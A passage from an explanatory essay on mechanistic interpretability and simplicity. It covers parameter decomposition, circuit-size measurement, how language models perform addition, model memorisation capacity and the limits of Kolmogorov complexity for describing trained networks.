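The formula also determines when two components should count as one. Two rank-one components that are both in use take 36 bits separately, but only 26 as a single component of rank two, because one name is enough. When only one is in use, the separate version takes 18 bits and the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits if the two occur together in more than four-ninths of the cases where at least one is in use. In general, the threshold is α / (α + log₂ C). If α is zero, everything merges into one component, and if α is very large,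 every component ends up with rank one. The number of parts therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of α.

Training can't minimise this formula directly, because the number of components in use and their ranks change in jumps. Braun and colleagues replace it with three smoother losses:

1. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
2. The second compares the network's output with the output from only the k components that seem to matter most for the input.
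3. The third penalises the strength of each direction in the active components, in a way that pushes weak directions towards zero.

The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so most functions must share neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, though some components also computed part of another function. Removing half of the components hardly affected the output, as long as the ones used for that input remained. The number of neurons, 50, would have been a poor measure of how many functions this network computes.

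The method had trouble with larger networks and depended heavily on k, which a researcher has to guess. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced k with a small network that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each component is for a given input. During training, the algorithm multiplies each component by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. The output must stay the same while the predicted importances become as small as possible. Every component in this version is a rank-one piece of a single matrix, and pieces that always occur together can later form a larger part.

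On the 100-function network, both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts. For the matrix leading out of them, the older method had found about 100 parts, while the newer one, applied to the same weights, found 50 pieces that work together as a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the newer result is right and that a poor choice of k caused the older one.

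### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They supplemented the earlier random ablation with an algorithm that searches for the most damaging way to ablate the supposedly unimportant pieces, and trained the pieces to withstand it. This makes the method less likely to miss pieces that matter only in certain combinations.

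They also had to prevent one piece from doing two unrelated jobs, which can happen even at rank one. To do this, they used a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is used. For a piece that is fully important N times, the penalty is proportional to N × log₂(1 + N). Splitting a piece with 1,000 uses into two with 500 each lowers the total penalty by about 10%.

The method could use up to 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 main matrices, and it used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, matter at any one position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues found that many of the 9,972 pieces respond to recognisable categories of input. They also found that pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, so counting heads would not have counted these pieces.

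Few pieces matter at a time, but the full set doesn't have a short description. Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on its matrix, so all 9,972 pieces take between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million weights in the original matrices. A full description would also have to specify when each piece matters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which develops the method further, treats this condition as part of the piece, along with the pattern it reads and the pattern it writes.

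### Where the counts disagree

The most obvious problem with counting parts is that the count depends on the units. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, but two parts if we count whole layers and attention heads. A fair comparison of two networks uses the same units for both, then checks whether other units give the same ranking. Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar check when comparing their method with transcoders, which replace a layer with a larger set of features that are mostly inactive. They counted active units per matrix, active units per layer and the total number of weights in active units, and their method came out ahead on all three. But it no longer had a clear lead when they trained both kinds of decomposition for the same objective.

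The count also depends on the type of ablation. Suppose that a neuron outputs 5 on every input and that later layers depend on this value. The neuron counts as a part if ablation sets it to zero, because that breaks the behaviour, but not if ablation sets it to its average, which is still 5.

Gao and colleagues replace the value of each removed node with its average. They rejected activation patching, which uses the value from a paired example instead, because both examples in a pair use the same variable name in the task about sets and strings. Swapping values between them never disturbs the nodes that copy the name, so the resulting circuit leaves these nodes out. The researchers found a stricter test, which replaces each removed node with values it takes on other inputs, much harder to satisfy, but they argue that using averages is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They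 also removed only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance on the task. This is good evidence that the circuit matters, but a stricter ablation would probably have produced a larger circuit.

Tolerances can also look stricter than they are. Bushnaq and colleagues measured their language model's loss when it predicts text with different sets of pieces. They then checked how far into its original training the model had reached the same loss.

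| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model's loss is 2.71, and it had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the 205 pieces per position explain a much weaker model than the one the researchers set out to explain. The pieces also fail under stronger attacks. The outputs differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure when the search for damaging ablations ran for 20 steps, and by more than 25 when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, and a long search may well find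 combinations that never arise in normal use. For circuits, it is best to report the size at many tolerances, as Gao and colleagues do. Their sparse networks have smaller circuits across the whole range, so the comparison doesn't depend on choosing a tolerance of 0.15.

Different behaviours often share neurons and weights, so we can't count a network's parts by adding up the circuits for separate tasks. If 20 circuits have 50 nodes each, and all share 30 of them and no others, the sum is 1,000 but there are only 430 different nodes. A circuit's nodes can also have connections that its task doesn't use. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the string-closing circuit have 41 edges, and the task uses only nine. Parameter decomposition can deal with both problems by assigning one neuron to many components, as in the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. We then count the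 jobs that neurons do, provided that the method has separated those jobs correctly.

Redundant parts raise a similar question. The seven-node bracket circuit is so small partly because the researchers removed components by hand and strengthened others to compensate. For example, one attention layer largely repeated the work of an earlier one. To justify the edit, they showed that replacing the later layer's output with a simple multiple of the earlier layer's output raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set it to zero. The unedited network still does the work twice, and whether the copy counts as a part depends on whether we want to describe the algorithm or the network that runs it.

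### Parts that work more than once

A network may also use the same part many times on one text. With 205 parts in use at each position, a text of 512 tokens involves about 105,000 uses of fewer than 10,000 parts. Counting each part once measures how much there is to describe, while counting every use measures how much work the network does. Gao and colleagues count each part once, since their switches apply to all positions at once.

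Counting only the parts that one input needs can make a lookup table look simpler than the trigonometric procedure. A network could have a separate neuron for each of the 12,769 pairs in the addition table. Each neuron would form a component of rank two, with one direction in and one out, and any input would need only one such component. By Braun and colleagues' formula, with eight bits for each strength, describing the component used on one input takes about 30 bits. The trigonometric network uses all five of its frequencies on almost every input, and the ten directions in its output map alone take 80 bits.

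Braun and colleagues use the formula to split up one network whose weights are already fixed, so this isn't an objection to its intended use. To compare a table with a procedure, we would also have to count the bits that describe the components themselves, and the table has thousands more components.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Even after researchers settle on the units, the ablation and the tolerance, they may not be able to find the smallest circuit. Consider a network that answers "yes" if at least one of its neurons is on, and that should answer "yes" to six inputs. Neuron A responds to inputs 1, 2 and 3, B to 4, 5 and 6, C to 1 and 4, D to 2 and 5, and E to 3 and 6. A and B are enough for all six inputs. But a search that removes one neuron at a time might remove A and then B. It would be left with C, D and E, and removing any of these would make the network answer two inputs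 wrongly.

This is an instance of the set cover problem, which means finding the fewest groups that together include every member. Computer scientists know of no method that solves all large cases in a reasonable time, and most believe that none exists. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) examined many versions of the circuit search for networks made of plain layers of neurons, and found that many are intractable in the same sense. Some remain intractable even when certain features of the network or the circuit are small, and for some, even finding a good approximation is intractable.

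Such proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest circuit questions that an algorithm can answer efficiently. An imperfect search is still useful, because the smallest circuit can be no larger than any circuit the search finds. The 12-node circuit, for example, shows that 12 nodes are enough to close a string.

Upper limits are less useful for comparing two networks. The search may work less well on ordinary networks than on sparse ones, which could explain part of the 16-fold difference between them. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning the search separately for each network and task. But they report that it often leaves in unnecessary nodes, and nobody knows how small the smallest circuits in the ordinary networks are.

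## How language models add: many small rules and tables

The networks that add modulo 113 learned only that task, whereas general language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with many other skills. Several groups of researchers have looked inside language models to see how they add. Their accounts differ, but none describes a full table, and even the researchers whose account is closest to a single procedure allow that the models may also use other methods.

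### Rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 answer bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Most of the analysis covers the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which has a single token for each number up to 1,000 and so produces the whole answer in one step.

In this model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the equals sign, and neurons in the last 16 layers, the second half of the network, then produce the answer. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for accurate answers, or about 3,200 neurons per operation.

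The researchers plotted how active each neuron was for every pair of numbers, and many plots showed simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder, or when the two numbers are equal. An algorithm compared the inputs that most activated each neuron with the inputs that a rule should cover, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons follow at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

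A pattern in a plot doesn't prove that the model uses the rule, so the researchers also ran ablations. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved most of the covered problems because several other rules also favour the right answer. The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons raised the score of the right answer less.

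These rules seem to have developed differently from the waves in the grokking networks, which fitted their training data by other means before switching to waves. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, starting with the earliest that was good at arithmetic. The final rules emerged gradually, and ablating the rules for a problem reduced accuracy in every copy. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, but their method could not show what happened before the first copy.

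Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, checked whether the rules depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Many of the same neurons mattered in all three forms, yet the largest model got 96.9% of multiplications right in code and only 75.4% in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' values from a successful run in code into a failed run in symbols repaired more than 80% of the failures in multiplication and over 97% in addition and subtraction. Copying the values of random neurons repaired almost none. So the model often has usable rules for a problem it gets wrong, but fails to activate them properly.

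The rule labels are less stable than the neurons. Only 54% of the shared neurons for addition received exactly the same labels in all three forms, and the average across the four operations was about 31%. Nikankin and colleagues warn that these human-defined categories may not be the ones that best describe the model.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described something closer to a single procedure. They tested two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

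After the first layer, GPT-J's internal values for a number fit a simple formula with nine coordinates. One coordinate places the number on a line according to its size. The other eight place it on four circles, two for each circle, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the paper calls the arrangement a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses these coordinates, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's values for that number with values for the right one. Inserting the actual values raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Values reconstructed from the nine helix coordinates raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method. The statistical method did better than the helix on some other tasks, including whole-number division by 5, so the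 helix probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

The sum 36 + 59 shows what the circles contribute. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. As in modular addition, a second circle makes up for limited precision. On the 100-number circle, 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees from 95, but on the 10-number circle, neighbouring last digits are ten times as far apart.

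In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is also the step in dispute for modular addition. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models', and they accept that Clock may be one method among several.

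### A rough estimate and a small table

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons, then drew a graph of how the active features influence one another on a single prompt. Even after pruning, such a graph often has hundreds of nodes, so they grouped similar features by hand.

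Researchers found two main paths that a language model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. That feature activates another for sums that end in 5. The second path therefore works like a table of single-digit sums that lists only the last digit of each answer.

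The estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. If the estimate of 92 means "somewhere from 88 to 97", the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95. A pupil using the school method would add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and add it to 3 and 5. The model needs no separate step for the carry, as long as its estimate is accurate enough. The tens digits alone can't provide such an estimate, because a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can give anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1.

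The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as when the model predicts the year in an academic citation. Volume 36 of a journal whose numbering starts from 1959 should date from 1995, and the same feature helps to predict the final 5, where a stored answer for "36 + 59 =" would be no use. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

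These graphs describe a substitute for the model. In a smaller test model, the largest set of transcoder features reproduced the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues analyse a single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the mechanism may still differ. They therefore changed features in the original model and found that the effects generally matched the graphs' predictions, with some deviations.

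### How far the accounts agree

Much of the disagreement comes from the level of detail. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers responds to sums with a particular last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a rule about remainders. A neuron whose activity rises and falls once every 100 numbers responds to a broad range of sums, so it resembles a rule about size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division, in which slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves determine properties such as whether it is even or odd. The slow waves would then provide a rough estimate and the fast waves an exact last digit, although nobody has shown this for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

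Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of a more complex mechanism. The rival study by Kantamneni and Tegmark gives this view some support. They fitted a formula made of waves and straight lines to the input of each important neuron in GPT-J. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The regular pattern accounts for most of what these neurons do, and the lost quarter of performance could be due to irregular rules or a poor fit.

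Models may not all add in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that several strategies work when each number is one token. The models' internal representations varied with the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. How the models split numbers into tokens determined whether waves appeared.

Transformers can also learn more orderly procedures. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained an accurate model on six-digit addition and reverse-engineered its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which used them for both addition and subtraction. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small model trained on multiplication represents the carry explicitly when the problems are suitably formatted. According to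 the paper, this is consistent with the findings about rules of thumb, because the training data of large language models never forced them to carry systematically. The large models in all these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may add differently.

### The size of a mixed solution

We can estimate what a mixed solution saves by designing one by hand. Suppose one table gives the last digit of the sum for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. A second table estimates the size of the sum. It divides the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 blocks of five and has an entry for each of the 400 pairs of blocks. For 36 and 59, the blocks are 35–39 and 55–59, so the sum is between 90 and 98. Every pair of blocks narrows the sum to nine consecutive numbers, no two of which have the same last digit, so the two tables always determine the answer.

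| Method for numbers from 0 to 99 | Stored entries | Bits for the entries | Kinds of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 10,000 | about 76,400 | look up |
| Last digits and blocks | 500 | about 2,450 | look up, match |
| School method | 100 | about 425 | look up, carry, join digits |

The last column is informal. Each method also needs instructions, which take perhaps a few hundred bits for the school method. Splitting the big table into small ones makes the description much shorter, but each split requires another operation to combine the results. So a mixed solution is simpler than the full table when measured in bits, but it uses more kinds of operation.

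The saving also depends on whether the mixed solution estimates size with a table or a rule. For numbers up to 999, the full table has a million entries, the second small table has 40,000 because there are now 200 blocks, and the school method still needs only 100. A model that estimates size with a rule, for example by adding positions along a line, avoids this growth, but the rule must be precise enough to choose between neighbouring candidates such as 85 and 95.

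Trained models are much less tidy. For addition in the largest Llama model, Naganna and colleagues sorted the neurons shared by all three forms of a problem into families of rules. For problems written in symbols, they assigned 2,304 labels across nine families, and one neuron can have several labels. Of these labels, 808 were for digit patterns in the result, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range. Only 22 were for particular results, the nearest thing here to entries in a full table. The collection has nine parts if we count families, and more than a thousand if we count smaller units.

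Its description may not be short either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of those in GPT-J, are enough to complete 80% of the prompts correctly. Their formula for each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers. At eight bits per number, the formulas take about 990,000 bits, 13 times as many as the full table of answers. The formulas also describe only what goes into the neurons.

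That comparison is unfair in one respect, because the neurons are also used for other tasks. In Llama 3 8B, only about 45% of the neurons important for one operation were unique to it. As with the 44 neurons and one cosine in *The Clock and the Pizza*, the description's length also depends on whether we describe the nine coordinates of the helix, which takes a few lines, or the thousands of neurons that approximately implement it.

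### How much table a model can hold

A model might use rules because it has no room for a full table. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that room in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits. The sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one only by storing it.

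After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to send the sequences using the model's predictions, as Alice does with Bob. The number of bits saved is how much the model has stored. They repeated this with more and more sequences until the saving stopped growing, and took the maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25.1 million bits, enough for roughly 35,600 sequences.

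Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. It averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Morris and colleagues give an overall figure of 3.6 bits per weight and call it a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

Other experiments have produced lower numbers. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per weight from artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per weight, again as a lower bound, for adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a finished model) on one model. The figure depends on the type of network, the data and the length of training.

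At 3.6 bits per weight, full addition tables would need the following space:

| Largest number | Entries | Bits | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10,000 | 76,400 | 21,000 |
| 999 | 1 million | 11 million | 3 million |
| 9,999 | 100 million | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| 99,999 | 10 billion | 176 billion | 49 billion |

If the rate of 3.6 bits per weight holds for much larger models than the ones in the experiment, a model with 8 billion weights could store all sums of four-digit numbers in about 5% of its capacity, but the table for five-digit numbers would take six times the model's capacity. The four-digit table would fit even at 0.8 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, the small network that adds modulo 113 could have stored its full table about nine times over in its 226,000 weights.

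Lack of space therefore can't be the whole reason these models don't store every two-digit sum, although addition has to share that space with everything else the models learn from their training text. At this rate, an 8-billion-weight model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate one such model's training text at around 7 terabytes, almost 2,000 times as much. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full and only then began to learn patterns the passages share.

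Training may also use each entry in a small table more often. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 100 of the 10,000 ordered pairs, as well as to dates and columns of figures, while the entry for 36 + 59 in a full table applies to only one pair. Each example that uses the entry for 6 and 9 can strengthen it, so a model could learn it long before seeing most of the individual sums.

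## Why the shortest program cannot be read off a trained network

Most of the bit counts so far describe programs, circuits and tables that we wrote by hand, so they are only upper limits. For example, 1,370 bits are enough for the trigonometric procedure, but a cleverer programmer might need fewer. Knowing the Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program, would remove this uncertainty, but no algorithm can calculate K in every case. Even if we knew K exactly, we couldn't tell from it whether a network had learned a table or a procedure.

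### No algorithm finds every shortest program

The proof resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest number that takes more than a dozen words to name". The phrase has twelve words, so it names a number that supposedly needs more than twelve.

Suppose someone had written a program that calculates K for any string of bits. We could build it into a longer program that does the following:

1. Go through all strings in order, starting with the shortest.
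2. Calculate K for each one.
3. Stop at the first string that needs more than n bits, and print it.

There is always such a string, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string. The longer program therefore always finishes. Suppose the calculator and these instructions take 10,000 bits together. If n is a million, writing n down takes another 20 bits. The whole program has 10,020 bits, yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the calculator can't exist.

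We can't reliably find K by running every program, from the shortest upwards, until one prints the string, because some programs run forever and no general test can distinguish them from programs that merely take a long time. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that people have told him K can be approximated, but he isn't sure how this gets around the problem, since a program that is still running might turn out to be the shortest. We can approximate K by running all programs side by side for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches K, but we have no general way of knowing when, so the problem remains.

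It is even harder to show that something is complex. Suppose a program searches through all proofs until it finds one showing that some string cannot be printed by any program of n bits or fewer, and then prints that string. This leads to the same contradiction once n exceeds the program's length. Any fixed set of sound axioms can therefore prove such statements only up to some limit on n. We can prove that a network's solution is simple by finding a short program for it. But if we fail to find one, the solution may be complex or we may not have searched well enough.

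One remedy is to stop every program after a set number of steps. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, point out that any computable time limit makes the search for the shortest description computable too. The search is still rarely practical. The program `(a+b)%113` has nine characters. There are about 6 × 10¹⁷ strings of nine printable characters, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 20 years to try them all. Each further character multiplies the time by 95. The search would also find Python's remainder operation rather than the waves the network uses.

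### The choice of language

Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant, which is the length of a translator (a program in one language that can run programs written in the other). If a translator takes 10,000 bits in either direction, K changes by at most 10,000 bits.

Some comparisons of description length hold even when the description language changes. A table of 12,769 random answers takes about 87,100 bits, and the trigonometric procedure takes 1,370. Even if a new language shortened the table by 10,000 bits and lengthened the procedure by 10,000, the table would still be more than 65,000 bits longer. But the trigonometric procedure is only about 1,300 bits longer than the remainder operation, and a change of language could easily reverse that order.

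We can also make the constant as large as we like. Suppose we change Python so that the program "0" prints a particular table of 12,769 random answers, and any program that starts with "1" runs the rest of its text as ordinary Python. The new language can still run every Python program, but the random table now takes one bit to describe and everything else takes one bit more than before. We have built the table into the language, much as Python has a built-in procedure for finding remainders, written as a percent sign.

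A sensible precaution is to choose the language before looking at the solutions, and to trust only differences large enough to remain when the language changes. Researchers who study a single trained network often want to know about smaller differences.

Anyone who argues from simplicity has to say which measure they mean, unless they assume that simplicity is an objective property that the various measures all track imperfectly. Some people do assume this, and conclude that the choice of measure matters little. Carlsmith, who calls the view "simplicity realism", prefers not to assume it. He has the impression that different measures often agree, but notes that this could have many explanations.

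### Function or effective program

The trigonometric procedure and the full table for addition modulo 113 give the same answers for all 12,769 pairs. They compute the same function, so K is the same for both, at most 72 bits in Python.

It doesn't help to ask for the complexity of the table itself. The following line produces all 12,769 answers in order:

```
[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]
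```

It has 51 characters, or 408 bits. Our earlier figure of 87,100 bits applies only to a code that stores each answer separately. In the same way, we could describe a network that contains the whole table as "a table filled in by this rule". To measure the mechanism, we need a code that requires us to spell out what the network does, whereas K allows any shorter route to the same result.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Some argue that simplicity is a property of the function a network computes. In the theory behind K, a program is any string that makes a universal machine compute something, so a network's weights, together with short instructions for running them, are already a program. They conclude that people should describe training as a search for simple functions rather than short programs. They also point out that a network's success on new inputs depends only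 on its function.

Others reply that training has no access to the function's shortest program. A function is simple if some short program computes it, but the training algorithm works only with the current weights and small changes to them. They compare a network to a chip that engineers can configure to act as many different circuits. Every configuration file has the same length, but one may produce a small circuit and another a large one. Two networks that compute the same function can also respond differently to the next training step, as in the first section's example of the rescaled neuron.

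The two sides are partly answering different questions, since one is studying the finished network and the other how training produces it. A preference for short effective programs would be one explanation of why networks learn functions that work well on new data, but only if the tasks people care about have simple solutions, which is a claim about the world, not about networks. K may be the right kind of measure for how simple those tasks are, even though it is the wrong one for the mechanism.

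### Equal lengths, unequal numbers of copies

A network's weights take the same number of bits to store whatever it has learned, so their stored length is not an easy substitute for the length of the shortest program. But many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the more settings compute a function, the fewer bits it takes to specify that function.

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online debate between the researchers Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, begins from this idea. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Choosing programs of a fixed length at random also favours short programs. Suppose a universal machine reads programs of 100 bits. A program that does its job in 20 bits and ignores the rest comes in 2⁸⁰ versions, and one that needs 30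 bits comes in 2⁷⁰, so a random choice is 1,024 times as likely to produce the 20-bit program.

Lucius argues that simple solutions leave more of a network's weights free to vary, so they take up a much larger share of all possible weight settings. If a solution takes up a share s, specifying it takes −log₂ s bits. This definition of description length needs no programming language except the network itself.

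Some of the duplicates don't affect the ranking. A layer of 512 different neurons can appear in about 2³⁸⁷⁵ orders, but this is true of every solution that uses 512 different neurons. Duplicates affect the ranking when one solution has freedom that another lacks. For example, if a neuron is never active, its outgoing weights can take any value. If it has 100 outgoing weights of 32 bits each, a solution that doesn't need the neuron saves 3,200 bits.

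We can't check all 2^7,200,000 settings of the adding network's weights, so researchers estimate the share that work from the settings close to a trained network, for instance by studying the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the outputs. The calculation also treats all settings as equally likely, but training starts from random weights and then follows the slope of the loss, so it may never come near most of the settings that would work.

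### No sharp line between mechanisms

If we replace a plus sign in a program with a minus sign, we get a different program, with nothing in between. A network's weights, however, can change gradually. Although a computer stores them in small steps, these steps are much too fine to separate one mechanism from another.

A network could contain both a table of the training answers and the trigonometric procedure, with an output layer that multiplies the table's scores by 1 − t and the procedure's scores by t. As t rises from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from a network that uses only the table to one that uses only the procedure.

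On the training pairs, the table and the procedure both score the right answer highest, so the network is right at every value of t. Suppose that on a held-out pair the table gives one wrong answer a score of 1 and all other answers 0. With five equally strong frequencies, the procedure scores the right answer at least 2.41 higher than any wrong one. The right answer then has the highest combined score once 2.41t exceeds 1 − t, which happens at about t = 0.29, or earlier if the procedure's margin is larger.

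The point at which we say the mechanism changes from the table to the procedure is our choice. The change isn't confined to 0.29, since the procedure already contributes to every score at 0.2 and the table still does at 0.3. Ablation doesn't settle the matter either. Removing either mechanism at any point between 0 and 1 causes no mistakes on the training answers but changes the exact scores, so neither seems necessary by the first measure and both seem necessary by the second.

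Real training can produce similar mixtures. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied gradually came to rely on its five frequencies, and no single pass turned it from a table into a procedure.

We can partly avoid the problem by reporting how much each mechanism contributes, as Nanda and colleagues did, instead of trying to name the one program that the network runs. We can also treat two settings of the weights as the same if their outputs differ by less than a chosen tolerance, for example after adding a little random noise to the weights. The description length then depends on the tolerance.

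At t = 0, the weights inside the procedure can take any value without affecting the output, but at t = 0.01 most of them affect it slightly. Some researchers hope to use this freedom in the weights to define the parts of an effective program mathematically, but no definition is generally accepted yet.

### Paying again for every step

Because a standard feed-forward network has no loops, it needs new components for each repeated step, and binary addition shows how much this matters. The school method works as it does for ordinary numbers, except that the only digits are 0 and 1. In Python, with the digits of a and b listed from right to left, this is:

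```
s=[];c=0
for x,y in zip(a,b):s+=[x^y^c];c=x&y|c&(x^y)
s+=[c]
```

The program has 60 characters, or 480 bits, however long the numbers are, because the loop in its second line handles every column. A circuit of logic gates has no loop, so it needs new gates for each column. The rightmost column takes two gates, since nothing is carried into it, and every other column takes five.

The code for the list of gates is the same as before, with four bits for what each gate does, plus the sources of its two inputs.

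| Length of the numbers | Program with a loop | Gates in the circuit | List of the gates | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 480 bits | 37 | about 590 bits | about 590,000 bits |
| 64 bits | 480 bits | 317 | about 7,000 bits | about 2 × 10⁴⁰ bits |
| 1,000 bits | 480 bits | 4,997 | about 150,000 bits | about 10⁶⁰⁵ bits |

The circuit is far shorter than the table but longer than the program. A code that could express "repeat these five gates" would make the description short again, but an ordinary feed-forward network has separate weights for each copy, and training has to set all of them. What the network learns about carrying in the third column doesn't automatically apply to the fortieth.

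The carries also take time. In 01111111 + 00000001, the carry passes through seven columns one after another. A network with too few layers for this has to use another circuit, such as one that first works out which blocks of columns would pass a carry on. Such a circuit takes fewer steps but more gates.

Pinon and colleagues worked out how many extra training examples a learner could need if its descriptions can't contain loops. They compared two idealised learners of functions that take n bits as input and return yes or no. Each learner chooses the shortest description that fits all its examples. One describes functions as Turing machines, a standard model of general-purpose programs, and the other as circuits of logic gates. The results for circuits also hold for simple neural networks that don't reuse their weights, because circuit and network descriptions differ in length by at most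 a constant factor.

A guarantee similar to the earlier bound on errors applies here, and the number of examples it requires grows roughly in proportion to the description length. By this guarantee, a learner that uses Turing machines can never do much worse than one that uses circuits, because a short interpreter lets a Turing machine run any circuit.

In the other direction, the advantage in examples can grow at least as fast as 2ⁿ/n if the Turing machines have no time limit. The proof uses a program that goes through all functions in order and picks the first one that no small circuit can approximate. The proof about K uses the same idea, but here the search is possible because a circuit always finishes. The resulting function is extremely slow to compute, though, so it isn't a realistic thing to learn.

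Pinon and colleagues prove that, for programs that run in a reasonable time, the advantage can grow almost in proportion to n. Their example is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. One short program answers this for inputs of any length. A circuit has to read every input bit, because changing any one changes the answer. With too few examples, the shortest circuit that fits them is too small to read all the bits, so it gets exactly half of all inputs right.

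The paper leaves open whether the advantage ever grows much faster than this. A proof that it doesn't would also show that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A proof that it does, by the paper's method, would settle another old question about the size of circuits. The advantage is limited for programs that run quickly, because a circuit can simulate a program step by step without being much larger than the number of steps requires.

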